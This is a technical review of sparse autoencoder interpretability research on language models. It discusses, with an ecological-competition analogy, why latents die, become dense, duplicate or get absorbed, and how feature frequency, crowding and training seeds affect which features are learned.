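Competition on each input doesn't fully explain ConSDL's success. Matching pursuit also makes latents compete, by choosing them one at a time and subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next, yet when feature frequencies were uneven it scored only 0.20 on the smaller set of features and 0.19 on the larger. ConSDL also recalculates the strengths of the active latents without the sparsity penalty after choosing them, and it penalizes latents that are active together and point in similar directions. When Choi and colleagues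 removed these parts in tests on real language model activations, the SAE ended up with thousands of dead or duplicate latents.

### Dedicated neurons in language models

A model's own neurons are a better test of how the model divides its capacity because they don't depend on a second round of training. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that represent any of more than 100 features. For each feature, they trained classifiers that used between 1 and 256 neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a feature, that neuron may be dedicated to it.

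"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" searched the early layers of language models for neurons that detect 21 compound words, such as "social security". Some neurons distinguished a compound from its separate words almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also fired for many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons was enough to pick out "social security" almost perfectly, although none of them was dedicated to it.

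Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to a context, such as French text, patent documents or code in the programming language Go. One neuron fired on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. Switching off a context neuron made the model's predictions worse in that context and hardly affected them elsewhere. The researchers could not rule out that these neurons also respond to very rare features.

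This is consistent with a rule that common features get their own neurons, since French is present on every token of a French document, while "social security" is present only where the phrase occurs. But the features also differ in other ways. Knowing that a text is French helps with almost every prediction in it, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this importance makes a full neuron worthwhile. Compound words are also especially easy to store in superposition, because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token.

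Gurnee and colleagues' results for grammar fit the rule less well. Verbs are much more common than Go code, but neither of the two verb neurons they examined closely matched a grammatical category exactly. One fired on all passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions, and the other fired on most verbs but not on passive ones. The model may divide verbs differently from grammarians, so a very common category need not correspond to any single feature.

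Only the larger models had single neurons for facts about people and for some contexts. Gurnee and colleagues relate this to the hypothesis that models learn features in order of how much they reduce the loss, so larger models learn rarer ones. They also expect larger models to split some features. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

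More recent work shows that neurons are useful units but does not relate them to feature frequency. Arora and colleagues used 300 sentence pairs for each of four kinds of subject-verb agreement to find the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that affect the choice of verb. On held-out sentences, a circuit of neurons could explain the model's behaviour as well as an equally small circuit of SAE latents. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 influential neurons, selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted those into six groups. Changing the activity of a whole group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups.

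The group labelled "Dallas" contained only two neurons. According to their descriptions, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to places in Texas. Neither seems to be dedicated to Dallas, even though it is a common word. By comparison, four neurons have descriptions that mention capitals. This is only one hand-picked circuit, and Arora and colleagues did not search for a Dallas neuron elsewhere. Still, it suggests that a model can handle a common concept with neurons that each respond to something broader.

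### Telling frequency from importance

The capacity models predict that frequency and importance both matter, and that they have different effects. Take the pair of features stored on one dimension as $h=f_1-f_2$, and let their frequencies be $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their importances $I_1$ and $I_2$, where importance is the weight of an error in the loss. The expected loss from storing both works out at

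$$\frac{p_1p_2\,(I_1+I_2)}{6}.$$

Suppose the second feature has a frequency of 1% and an importance of 1. The first feature could have the same values, or a frequency of 0.1% and an importance of 10. In both cases, leaving the first feature out adds about 0.0033 to the loss. But sharing the dimension adds 0.000033 in the first case and 0.000018 in the second. So if two features are equally valuable overall, the more common one benefits more from having its own dimension.

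If a feature is perpendicular to the others and has no latent, it increases an SAE's reconstruction error by its frequency times its average squared activation when active. Giving a latent to a feature with activations three times as large therefore reduces the error by the same amount at one ninth of the frequency. The error doesn't include a feature's importance to the model, so this holds even if the model's later layers don't use the feature.

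The synthetic experiments isolate the effect of frequency well because their features differ little in size. In SynthSAEBench, average activations range from 4 to 5, a factor of about 1.6 when squared, while frequencies differ by a factor of 800. There is also no later network that uses the features, so none can be important to one. These experiments therefore show that training an SAE can favour common features even when importance plays no part.

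The three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that the same thing happens in a language model. A concept that appears once in 5 million tokens would probably have a latent in the largest SAE but not in the two smaller ones. The concept's importance to the model is the same in all three cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Importance could still help explain why some concepts had a latent and other equally frequent concepts in the same SAE did not.

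The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so French was equally common for each. Yet switching off one neuron that detects French raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by only 0.2% in the largest. Frequency alone therefore does not determine how much a model relies on a particular neuron. The result is weaker evidence about how important French itself is, because the largest model has over 40 times as many neurons and may have several that detect French.

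A more direct experiment, which none of these studies ran, would train two models on the same text but weight errors on one kind of token less in one model's loss. The feature for those tokens would then matter less in that model but be just as frequent, and researchers could check whether it still had its own neuron.

On present evidence, a feature's frequency is a useful predictor of whether it gets its own SAE latent, if the type of SAE and its number of living latents are known. Nobody appears to have measured whether frequency also predicts which features get their own neurons once importance is held constant, and the examples conflict. The strong relation for latents is therefore not evidence that common features won a competition inside the model.

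## Are dead latents losers and dense latents generalists?

In an SAE, some latents never fire (dead latents), while others fire on a large share of all tokens (dense latents). Comparing dead latents to extinct species and dense latents to generalist species is probably misleading. Most dead latents seem to fail because of how training starts or proceeds, before their usefulness is tested, and most of the dense latents that researchers can explain have a single function.

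### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training updates a weight only if a small change to it would alter the loss. If a latent outputs zero on every input, a small change to its encoder weights usually leaves the output at zero. Changing its decoder direction has no effect either, because the SAE multiplies that direction by zero. The latent therefore receives no gradient, even if it could become useful.

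A competitively excluded species would decline again even if a few members arrived. A dead latent is more like a species with no members left to arrive, so its inactivity does not show whether it could compete if it became active again.

The February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) discusses very wide SAEs in which most latents fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Their encoder directions were nearly identical, but their decoder directions were indistinguishable from random. Anthropic concluded that the sparsity penalty had killed these latents before they learned a useful direction. The random decoders support this, because a latent that had learned a feature and then lost it to another latent would probably still have a decoder direction pointing partly towards it.

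Researchers revive dead latents in two main ways. Resampling periodically gives them new weights that point towards whatever the SAE reconstructs badly. An auxiliary loss instead gives them a task of their own. In the version that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* introduced, a latent counts as dead after about 10 million tokens without firing. The dead latents with the strongest responses, typically 512 of them, then try to reconstruct the error of the main SAE, $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

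$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is the dead latents' reconstruction and $\alpha$ is typically 1/32. The second term trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the living latents miss. In the same work, each latent's encoder direction also started parallel to its decoder direction. With neither measure, up to 90% of latents died in tests on GPT-2 Small. With both, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

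*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) compares SAEs with and without an auxiliary loss in a single set-up, where each SAE has 9,216 latents and is trained on Gemini's vector representations of medical text. With 64 latents active at a time, the auxiliary loss cut the share of dead latents from 29.4% to 0.4%. With 128 active, it cut the share from 14.1% to 2.0%.

Other methods try to prevent latents from dying from the start. The recipe in the January 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* sets the initial biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input, raises the sparsity penalty gradually from zero, and adds a small penalty that pushes silent latents back towards their firing threshold. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that restarting latents made training on one language model unstable unless the procedure also reset those latents' thresholds.

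### Deaths decided before training

A latent's starting direction can determine whether it dies. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on many kinds of model. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules.

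They traced the difference to the average activation vector, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. Before training, when the biases are zero, a latent with encoder direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ computes

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}+\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}).$$

The first part is the same for every input. If it is large and negative, the latent never fires, and if it is large and positive, the latent fires on every input. Only latents roughly perpendicular to $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ respond to differences between inputs. One offset can therefore produce both never-on and always-on latents, without any difference in what they have learned.

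If activations vary roughly as a bell curve, the share of latents that start out unable to rise above zero is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma=\frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert}.$$

$\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate, $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. The formula gives almost no dead latents at $\gamma=1$, 20% at $\gamma=5$ and 39% at $\gamma=15$. In a TopK SAE, a latent must also rank among the $k$ strongest on at least one input to stay alive. If 64 of 8,192 latents can be active at once, the corresponding formula gives about 94% dead at $\gamma=5$. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the initial rate of deaths from negative outputs and 0.89 with the initial rate of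 deaths from low rank.

Only the low-ranked latents are losing to other latents, and Simon and colleagues found that they recover differently from the rest. In artificial data with $\gamma=20$, they revived within about 200,000 training steps, as the winning latents reduced their activations. This resembles what ecologists call competitive release, in which a species spreads after a stronger competitor declines. Latents with permanently negative outputs revived only as the SAE's bias slowly learned $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, and never revived if the researchers froze the bias. The auxiliary loss gives them no gradient either, because it also passes their outputs through a ReLU.

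Subtracting the mean before training removes the offset. On the protein model ESM3, this cut the initial share of dead latents from 83% to near zero without an auxiliary loss. It also increased the number of known biological concepts captured by an SAE with 2,048 latents from 61 to 100, out of 187. An uncentred SAE four times as large captured only 73. This suggests that the dead latents were not surplus. Centring may also have improved latents that would have stayed active anyway, but the latents that were active without it had clearly left many concepts unrepresented.

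Even with centring, about 58% of latents were still dead after training for Evo1, a DNA model in which four of 4,096 directions carry 99% of the variation. This is the closest case to a real shortage of resources, since thousands of latents compete over a few directions. Yet rescaling all directions to vary equally eliminated these deaths. Rescaling adds no information, so the dead latents did have something to represent, but representing it would have reduced the original loss only slightly.

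For every language model they tried, Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents. The mean offset is therefore unlikely to explain most dead latents in language model SAEs. The sparsity penalty and the number of latents may matter more there.

### Keeping units alive and keeping them different

Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, predicted separate causes for dead and duplicate units. The network has no decoder and does not reconstruct its input. Each unit outputs a distance $d_j\ge0$, with a low value meaning a good match, and training minimizes

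$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sum_j e^{-d_j}\;-\;\sum_j\log\mathrm{Var}(d_j)\;+\;\lVert\mathrm{Corr}(d)-I\rVert^2.$$

The first term requires at least one unit to match each input. Its gradient for unit $j$ is

$$r_j=\frac{e^{-d_j}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k}},$$

the unit's share of responsibility for the input, so the units that match best learn most. Oursland predicted that units would collapse with this term alone. The variance term should keep them alive, and the decorrelation term should stop them from copying one another. The tests used 64 units and the MNIST digits.

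| Terms in the loss | Dead units | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Matching only | 64 of 64 | Not reported |
| Matching and variance | 0 | 1,875 |
| Matching, variance and decorrelation | 0 | 29 |
| Variance and decorrelation only | 0 | 28 |

Redundancy is the sum of the squared correlations between units, and would be 4,032 if all 64 behaved identically. Dividing the measured redundancy by this maximum gives an average squared correlation of 0.47 without decorrelation and 0.007 with it.

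The predictions held, but the units in the first row did not lose a competition. The entropy of the responsibilities was 4.16, which equals $\ln 64$, so all 64 units shared every input equally. If one unit had excluded the others, it would have taken nearly all the responsibility. Every unit could achieve the best score by outputting zero for everything, because a distance of zero counts as a perfect match. The variance prediction was also easy to confirm, since $-\log\mathrm{Var}(d_j)$ grows without limit as a unit's output becomes constant. The last row shows that units could stay alive and distinct without the matching term.

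An SAE can have few dead latents and still contain many redundant ones, so a lower dead count does not prove that the SAE has learned more features.

Oursland also argues that the decoders in ordinary SAEs keep latents from dying, because a missing feature raises the reconstruction error, and this error revives the latent. But a latent that is inactive on every input gets no gradient from the error, so the error cannot revive it.

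### When a death counts as exclusion

The invasion test can distinguish surplus dead latents from failures of training. Suppose a dead latent gets a small activation on one input and points towards the remaining error, $\mathbf{r}$. This lowers the sparse coding loss $E$ at the rate $\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert-\lambda$, so the latent can grow only if the error is longer than the penalty $\lambda$. Dorrell derives the same condition for an ideal SAE trained on a whole dataset. If no input has a remaining error longer than $\lambda$, no additional latent can lower the loss, so any dead latents are surplus. If some input has a larger error, a new latent could still lower the loss, and the death is a failure of training.

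By this standard, many latents die for reasons other than exclusion. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found dead latents in two types of SAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, although their artificial data had four times as many features as the SAEs had latents. The deaths were most common when only about 15 latents were active per input, and they persisted despite an auxiliary loss. The apparently dead latents did fire occasionally, but a latent that represented any one feature well would not have looked dead, because even the rarest feature would occur about 500 times in the million inputs used for counting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had settled into poor local minima. Similarly, the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues had 22 million dead latents but no latent for about 40% of London boroughs.

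Competition for places among the active latents contributes to deaths. In *Explanations that Transfer*, the share of dead latents without an auxiliary loss fell from 29.4% to 14.1% and then 4.1% as the number of active latents per input rose from 64 to 128 and then 256. But the auxiliary loss revived nearly all the dead latents while the number of places stayed at 64, so the shortage of places did not make their deaths inevitable.

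An auxiliary loss might also keep alive latents that would die again without it. Resampling is a better test because a restarted latent gets no further help until the next round. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small with four rounds of resampling generally ended with few dead latents, so most restarted latents had survived. But the number of dead latents does not show how many of the survivors represented something new. A full invasion test would restart dead latents, continue ordinary training and check whether the survivors reduced the error in ways that the established latents could not.

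### Where dense latents come from

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are a by-product of SAE training. They took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared again. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

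This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but it does not show that the model uses it. A large average activation can produce latents that are always on, and removing its direction would eliminate them too. Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents aligned with the SAE's decoder bias, which tends to absorb the average, so some dense latents may reflect a constant offset.

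Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have such a partner. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is $+2$ on one token and $-3$ on another, one latent outputs 2 on the first token and its partner outputs 3 on the second.

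Dorrell worked out when this split is optimal for a single quantity. With a very small sparsity penalty, an ideal SAE uses one latent if the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, and two opposite latents otherwise. The SAE's bias is then at the quantity's median, so each latent fires on at most half of the inputs. This fits the observation that dense latents never fire on more than about 50% of tokens. The pairs disappear if the SAE allows negative activations.

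*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* suggested instead that, in the GPT-2 Small pairs, one latent cancels accidental activity that training failed to remove from the other. This would require both latents to fire on the same token, but the April 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes them as firing on different tokens, which favours Dorrell's explanation. On Dorrell's account, a dense pair is one feature spread over two latents, the opposite of a polysemantic unit.

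The same issue examined the ten densest units among 30 million in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks. Six had plausible meanings, such as content words, newlines and commas, but the units did not form opposite pairs. So the pairing depends on the tool, but dense units with a clear meaning appear in both.

### What dense latents respond to

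Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes.

| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with that distance |
| Context-binding | A topic that differs from one text to another | Effect on the model's continuation |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next-token scores | Alignment with those directions |
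| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90% of the 100 most affected tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Prediction of firing from parts of speech |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Alignment with that direction |

Most of these latents, like the position latents in GPT-2, fire often but don't serve unrelated features, so they are not generalists in that sense. The paragraph latents did not respond to artificially inserted line breaks, which suggests that they track real paragraphs and not just formatting.

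The nullspace class is the largest at layer 25. Its latents align with the near-nullspace of the unembedding, the model's final matrix. These are the directions in activation space that hardly change the next-token scores the matrix produces. Of the latents aligned with the near-nullspace, 75% are dense, and these dense ones make up 40% of all dense latents in that SAE.

These directions can still affect predictions because the model rescales its activations before applying the matrix. Suppose the part of an activation that affects the scores has length 3 and the part in the near-nullspace has length 4. The total length is 5, so rescaling it to 1 leaves the part that affects the scores with length 0.6. Without the near-nullspace part, that length would be 1, so the scores would differ more and the model would be more confident.

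Sun and colleagues confirmed this for one pair of latents. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy of the model's predictions (made them more confident). The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. Such a pair is useful for many kinds of text but has only one function. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so their function remains unknown.

More than half of the dense latents fit none of the six classes. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features, which would make them generalists. Even when the dense features are real, the latents may not match the directions the model uses. This is because dense latents fire together so often that many different mixtures of them reconstruct the activations equally well.

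### Latents whose topic changes with the text

Context-binding latents are the best candidates for real generalists. They occur mainly in the middle layers and fire on long stretches of text about one topic, but the topic changes between texts. In one text, a latent fired on facts about a casino while its opposite partner fired on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents separated passages about healthcare from passages about a press conference.

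To test whether these latents affect behaviour, Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the start of a text and pushed its activations towards one latent or the other. A second language model compared the continuation with each latent's examples from that text and judged which set it resembled more. For one pair of latents, 81.5% of the changes in this judgement were in the intended direction. When the examples came from other texts, the judge could not decide in 53% to 80% of cases, compared with 2% to 5% when they came from the same text. These figures come from the pairs that responded best to steering.

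A latent with one fixed topic would have matched examples from other texts too. These latents are not necessarily polysemantic, though, because they may have the single role of marking which of two topics is currently active. In the same way, the pronoun "she" refers to different people in different stories but has the same grammatical role in each. The latents could also represent an abstract property not yet identified. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to find out how later layers use the signal.

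### Dense latents that depend on the settings

The number of dense latents also depends on how researchers train the SAE. If 512 of 2,048 latents must fire on every token, the average latent fires on 25% of tokens, whatever the features are. With 32 active latents out of 131,072, the average is 0.02%.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, had many dense latents when 512 latents were active per token. The effect began at about 256. With so many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by learning the directions in which they vary most and using those on most tokens. The latents were noticeably harder to interpret, and switching one off affected more of the model's next-token scores. They may be closer to true generalists than most dense latents in sparser SAEs, but they result from a loose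 limit on activity.

Changing the penalty can have a similar effect. Anthropic reports in its February 2024 notes that replacing the usual sparsity penalty with one that levels off for strong activations produced many more dense latents. These were harder to interpret, and increasing the penalty did not remove them.

Other researchers now train SAEs to avoid dense latents. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a newer public collection of SAEs for Gemma models, trained with an extra penalty on frequent firing, which prevented dense latents from forming. If the model's activations still contain dense signals, as the experiment on layer 25 suggests they would, those signals must be spread over latents that fire less often or left in the reconstruction error, so the lack of dense latents in such an SAE isn't evidence that the model has no dense features.

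## Do similar features exclude one another?

If limiting similarity applies to latents as it does to species, two very similar latents should rarely both survive training. This is the most distinctive prediction of the ecological models because it depends on a latent's neighbours and not only on the latent itself. The evidence supports this prediction only for near-duplicates, which are rare among live latents. Moderately similar latents persist together, and they reappear more reliably than isolated ones when researchers retrain the SAE.

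### Similar in direction, similar in activity

In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that latents with similar decoder directions don't necessarily fire on the same inputs, or vice versa, even in an SAE that reconstructs its inputs perfectly. Two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together.

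Both kinds of similarity matter for competition. If latent $j$ has activation $h_j$ and a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ of length 1, the expected reconstruction error contains the term

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[h_jh_k]\,(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_k)$$

for each pair of latents. It is natural, though an inference, to treat this term as the strength of competition between them over a whole dataset. It is zero if the directions are perpendicular or if the latents never fire together. On a single input, latents with a cosine similarity of 0.97 can both be active only if their carrying capacities differ by less than about 3%. Over a dataset, both can survive by winning on different inputs. However, if two latents never fire together, this may itself be a result of earlier competition.

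Dorrell derived a more exact condition for an ideal SAE, in which the limit on similarity depends on how the two latents activate together. Suppose latent 2 has an average activation of 1 and is sometimes off. If its activation never falls below 0.6 while latent 1 is off, the pair is unstable when their cosine similarity is above 0.4. If latent 2 is sometimes off and sometimes strongly active while latent 1 is off, the pair meets the condition at any positive similarity. The same condition applies with the roles swapped. Two rare features that occur independently meet it at every angle, so an ideal SAE could keep both however similar their directions were.

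(The "rivalry" that Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, found in Gemma 2 2B is a negative correlation between latents' activations, stronger for questions that the model answered inconsistently, and does not concern which latents survive training.)

### Dead twins

The clearest sign of exclusion comes from an appendix by Michaud and colleagues. They measured how similar each latent's decoder direction was to its nearest neighbour's in Gemma Scope SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined further, which had about 262,000 latents, the nearest neighbour of each of these latents was dead, meaning it never fired in over 250 million tokens.

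If similar latents exclude one another, some dead latents should point in almost exactly the same direction as live ones. Latents that die before learning anything tend to have random-looking decoders. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold of such characters, until two latents came so close that the pressure to reduce the number of active latents killed one. Confirming this would require a record of training. Even if they are right, this kind of exclusion can explain very few deaths, because 100 latents are only 0.04% of this SAE.

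The type of sparsity penalty may also matter. One latent can represent a feature of strength 2 with an activation of 2, or two identical latents can each contribute 1. A penalty on total activity is the same either way, so it does not discourage duplication. A penalty on the number of active latents doubles if both fire. Gemma Scope SAEs use the second kind of penalty. When Michaud and colleagues used the first kind on Inception-v1, a network that classifies images, a substantial share of the 7,680 latents had a very close neighbour. They suggest that some of these could be duplicates. The SAEs also differ in model, data and size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

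A direct test would be to copy a live latent, rotate the copy by a few degrees, and continue training under each penalty to see whether the copy dies, moves away or persists. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

### Crowded latents recur more often

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied less extreme similarity. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, using three random seeds. They defined a latent's crowding as its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. They called a latent stable if each of the other two SAEs had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it, and unstable if neither did. They excluded latents with a match in only one.

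Crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that every training run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave more freedom in where to place the latents. With 64 latents active per token, crowding alone predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency. AUROC is the probability that the predictor ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5. Adding frequency to crowding raised the score only to 0.818. Crowding was also the best single predictor in GPT-2 Small, though it scored only 0.698.

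Crowding and stability both depend on the angles between decoder directions, so the result could be an artefact of geometry. To check this, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the comparison SAE, which keeps the angles within it but destroys any real correspondence with the first SAE. No rotated pair reached the 0.7 threshold for stability, so they labelled the best-matching latents as stable, in the same proportion as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.501.

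A crowded latent could still match one of its counterpart's neighbours by mistake, so Lim and colleagues compared the activations of matched latents on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90, and it was highest for the most crowded latents. For the second-best match, it was 0.03 or less. The matched latents therefore respond to the same inputs, although this does not show that they affect the model's output in the same way.

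These results do not contradict competitive exclusion, because features that recur across runs may still be unable to coexist within one, just as a bird species found on three islands may be unable to live beside a close competitor. Lim and colleagues also included only latents that fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, which left out any that had died after being outcompeted. The cutoff removed only 2.7% of latents, so few such cases can be missing. This does not show that exclusion was rare, however, because training included an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents, and a latent outcompeted in one region may move to another instead of dying.

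The activation check provides better evidence about coexistence. A stable latent's activations hardly correlated with those of its nearest neighbour in the same SAE (median correlation 0.03 or less). Neighbours therefore persist while mostly responding to different tokens. They may be dividing the inputs between them or firing independently, and the correlation can't easily separate the two cases. Two latents that each fire on 0.8% of tokens, and never together, have a correlation of about $-0.008$, which is hard to distinguish from the zero expected under independence.

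Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts that need many latents in every run. In ecological terms, crowding would then indicate a rich habitat, where abundant resources outweigh stronger competition. To measure the effect of competition alone, researchers would have to compare crowded and isolated latents that reduce the reconstruction error by similar amounts. Near-duplicates were almost absent from these SAEs, so the study does not test the range of similarity where exclusion is most likely.

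### What changes from one training run to the next

Many latents do not recur across SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose found a 30% overlap between two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. The overlap was 42% for smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M. Across nine SAEs trained on that model, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

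Some of the latents without a counterpart were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activity well. If a latent like this is missing from another run, other latents in that run may have excluded it, or they may cover the same inputs in a different way.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for the second possibility. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less often and mostly responded to surface patterns such as punctuation or fragments of words. To allow for this lower firing rate, they switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but this still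 did less harm to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but the subspace they spanned did. Each run seems to divide the same region of activation space along different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had their own directions and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. This resembles the ring of competing species, where the starting populations determined which of several stable sets survived.

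Similar features may remain stable as long as there are enough dimensions to tell them apart, which would reconcile this result with the finding that crowded latents are more stable. The unstable latents in GPT-2 still spanned roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions, so they could share a subspace without being close neighbours, while twenty features in a plane are far more crowded.

Spare latents also make training runs differ. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the average similarity between runs was 0.77. They attribute the gap to several latents in one SAE matching the same feature about equally well. On this account, latents that compete for the same feature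 can coexist when latents are plentiful, contrary to strict exclusion.

In a real language model, Pythia 160M, they found that latents that fired more often were more similar across runs. Average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent, but these two groups contain only 127 and 33 latents. Across the frequency ranges containing the other 99%, average similarity rose only from 0.74 to 0.89, and it varied widely within each range. This helps explain why frequency was a much weaker predictor than crowding in the experiments of Lim and colleagues.

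Unfinished training doesn't fully explain seed dependence either. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%. In SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on total activity, under 1% of latents were unstable, but these SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, so checking whether latents recur across seeds can distinguish trained from random models where explanation scores may not.

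### How a specific latent takes over part of a general one

When a general latent splits into more specific ones, the specific latents can still cover the whole feature. For example, in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for those starting with uppercase "L". Absorption, by contrast, leaves gaps in a general latent that are easy to overlook.

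The SAE in which a latent for "short" fires in place of the "starts with S" latent was trained on Gemma 2 2B. The "short" latent's direction has a similarity of 0.12 with the model's direction for words that start with S, about a fifth of the general latent's similarity. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model's preference for the correct first letter dropped sharply. After they removed the part of its decoder that pointed along the "starts with S" direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent had therefore taken over the general latent's role of supplying first-letter information that the model uses.

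Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then changed the data so that one feature, present on 5% of inputs, occurred only alongside another that was present on 25%. The latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the latent for the rarer feature pointed towards the sum of the two features' directions.

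The competition equations explain this pattern once the SAE has learned these directions. If the general feature has direction $\mathbf{g}$ and the specific one has direction $\mathbf{c}$, the absorbing latent points along $(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt2$, and its similarity to the general latent is 0.71. When both features are present, the absorbing latent matches the input at 1.41 and the general latent at 1. Their ratio is exactly the limit for coexistence, $1/0.71=1.41$, so any sparsity penalty raises it past the limit and turns off the general latent. When only the general feature is present, the absorbing latent matches at 0.71 and the general latent at 1, so the penalty turns off the absorbing latent instead. This calculation is an inference, but it gives the same division of inputs that Chanin and colleagues observed.

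### Is absorption a form of niche partitioning?

Competing species can coexist by using different resources or places, as the two barnacles do on the shore. Ecologists call this niche partitioning. Absorption has a similar result, because the general latent fires only on inputs where the specific one does not.

However, absorption happens because the sparsity penalty favours one active latent over two, not because it relieves competition between the original latents. The competition term between them was already zero before absorption because their directions were perpendicular, even though they often fired together. It is still zero afterwards because they never fire together. Absorption also makes the latents' directions more similar, whereas competing species usually evolve to become less similar.

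The general latent also loses inputs to the latent for a rarer feature, which is the opposite of common features displacing rare ones. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared absorption rates for the 26 first letters in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. Absorption tended to be slightly higher for common letters than for rare ones (rank correlation 0.40), and rare letters such as Q, J and X had rates below 0.1.

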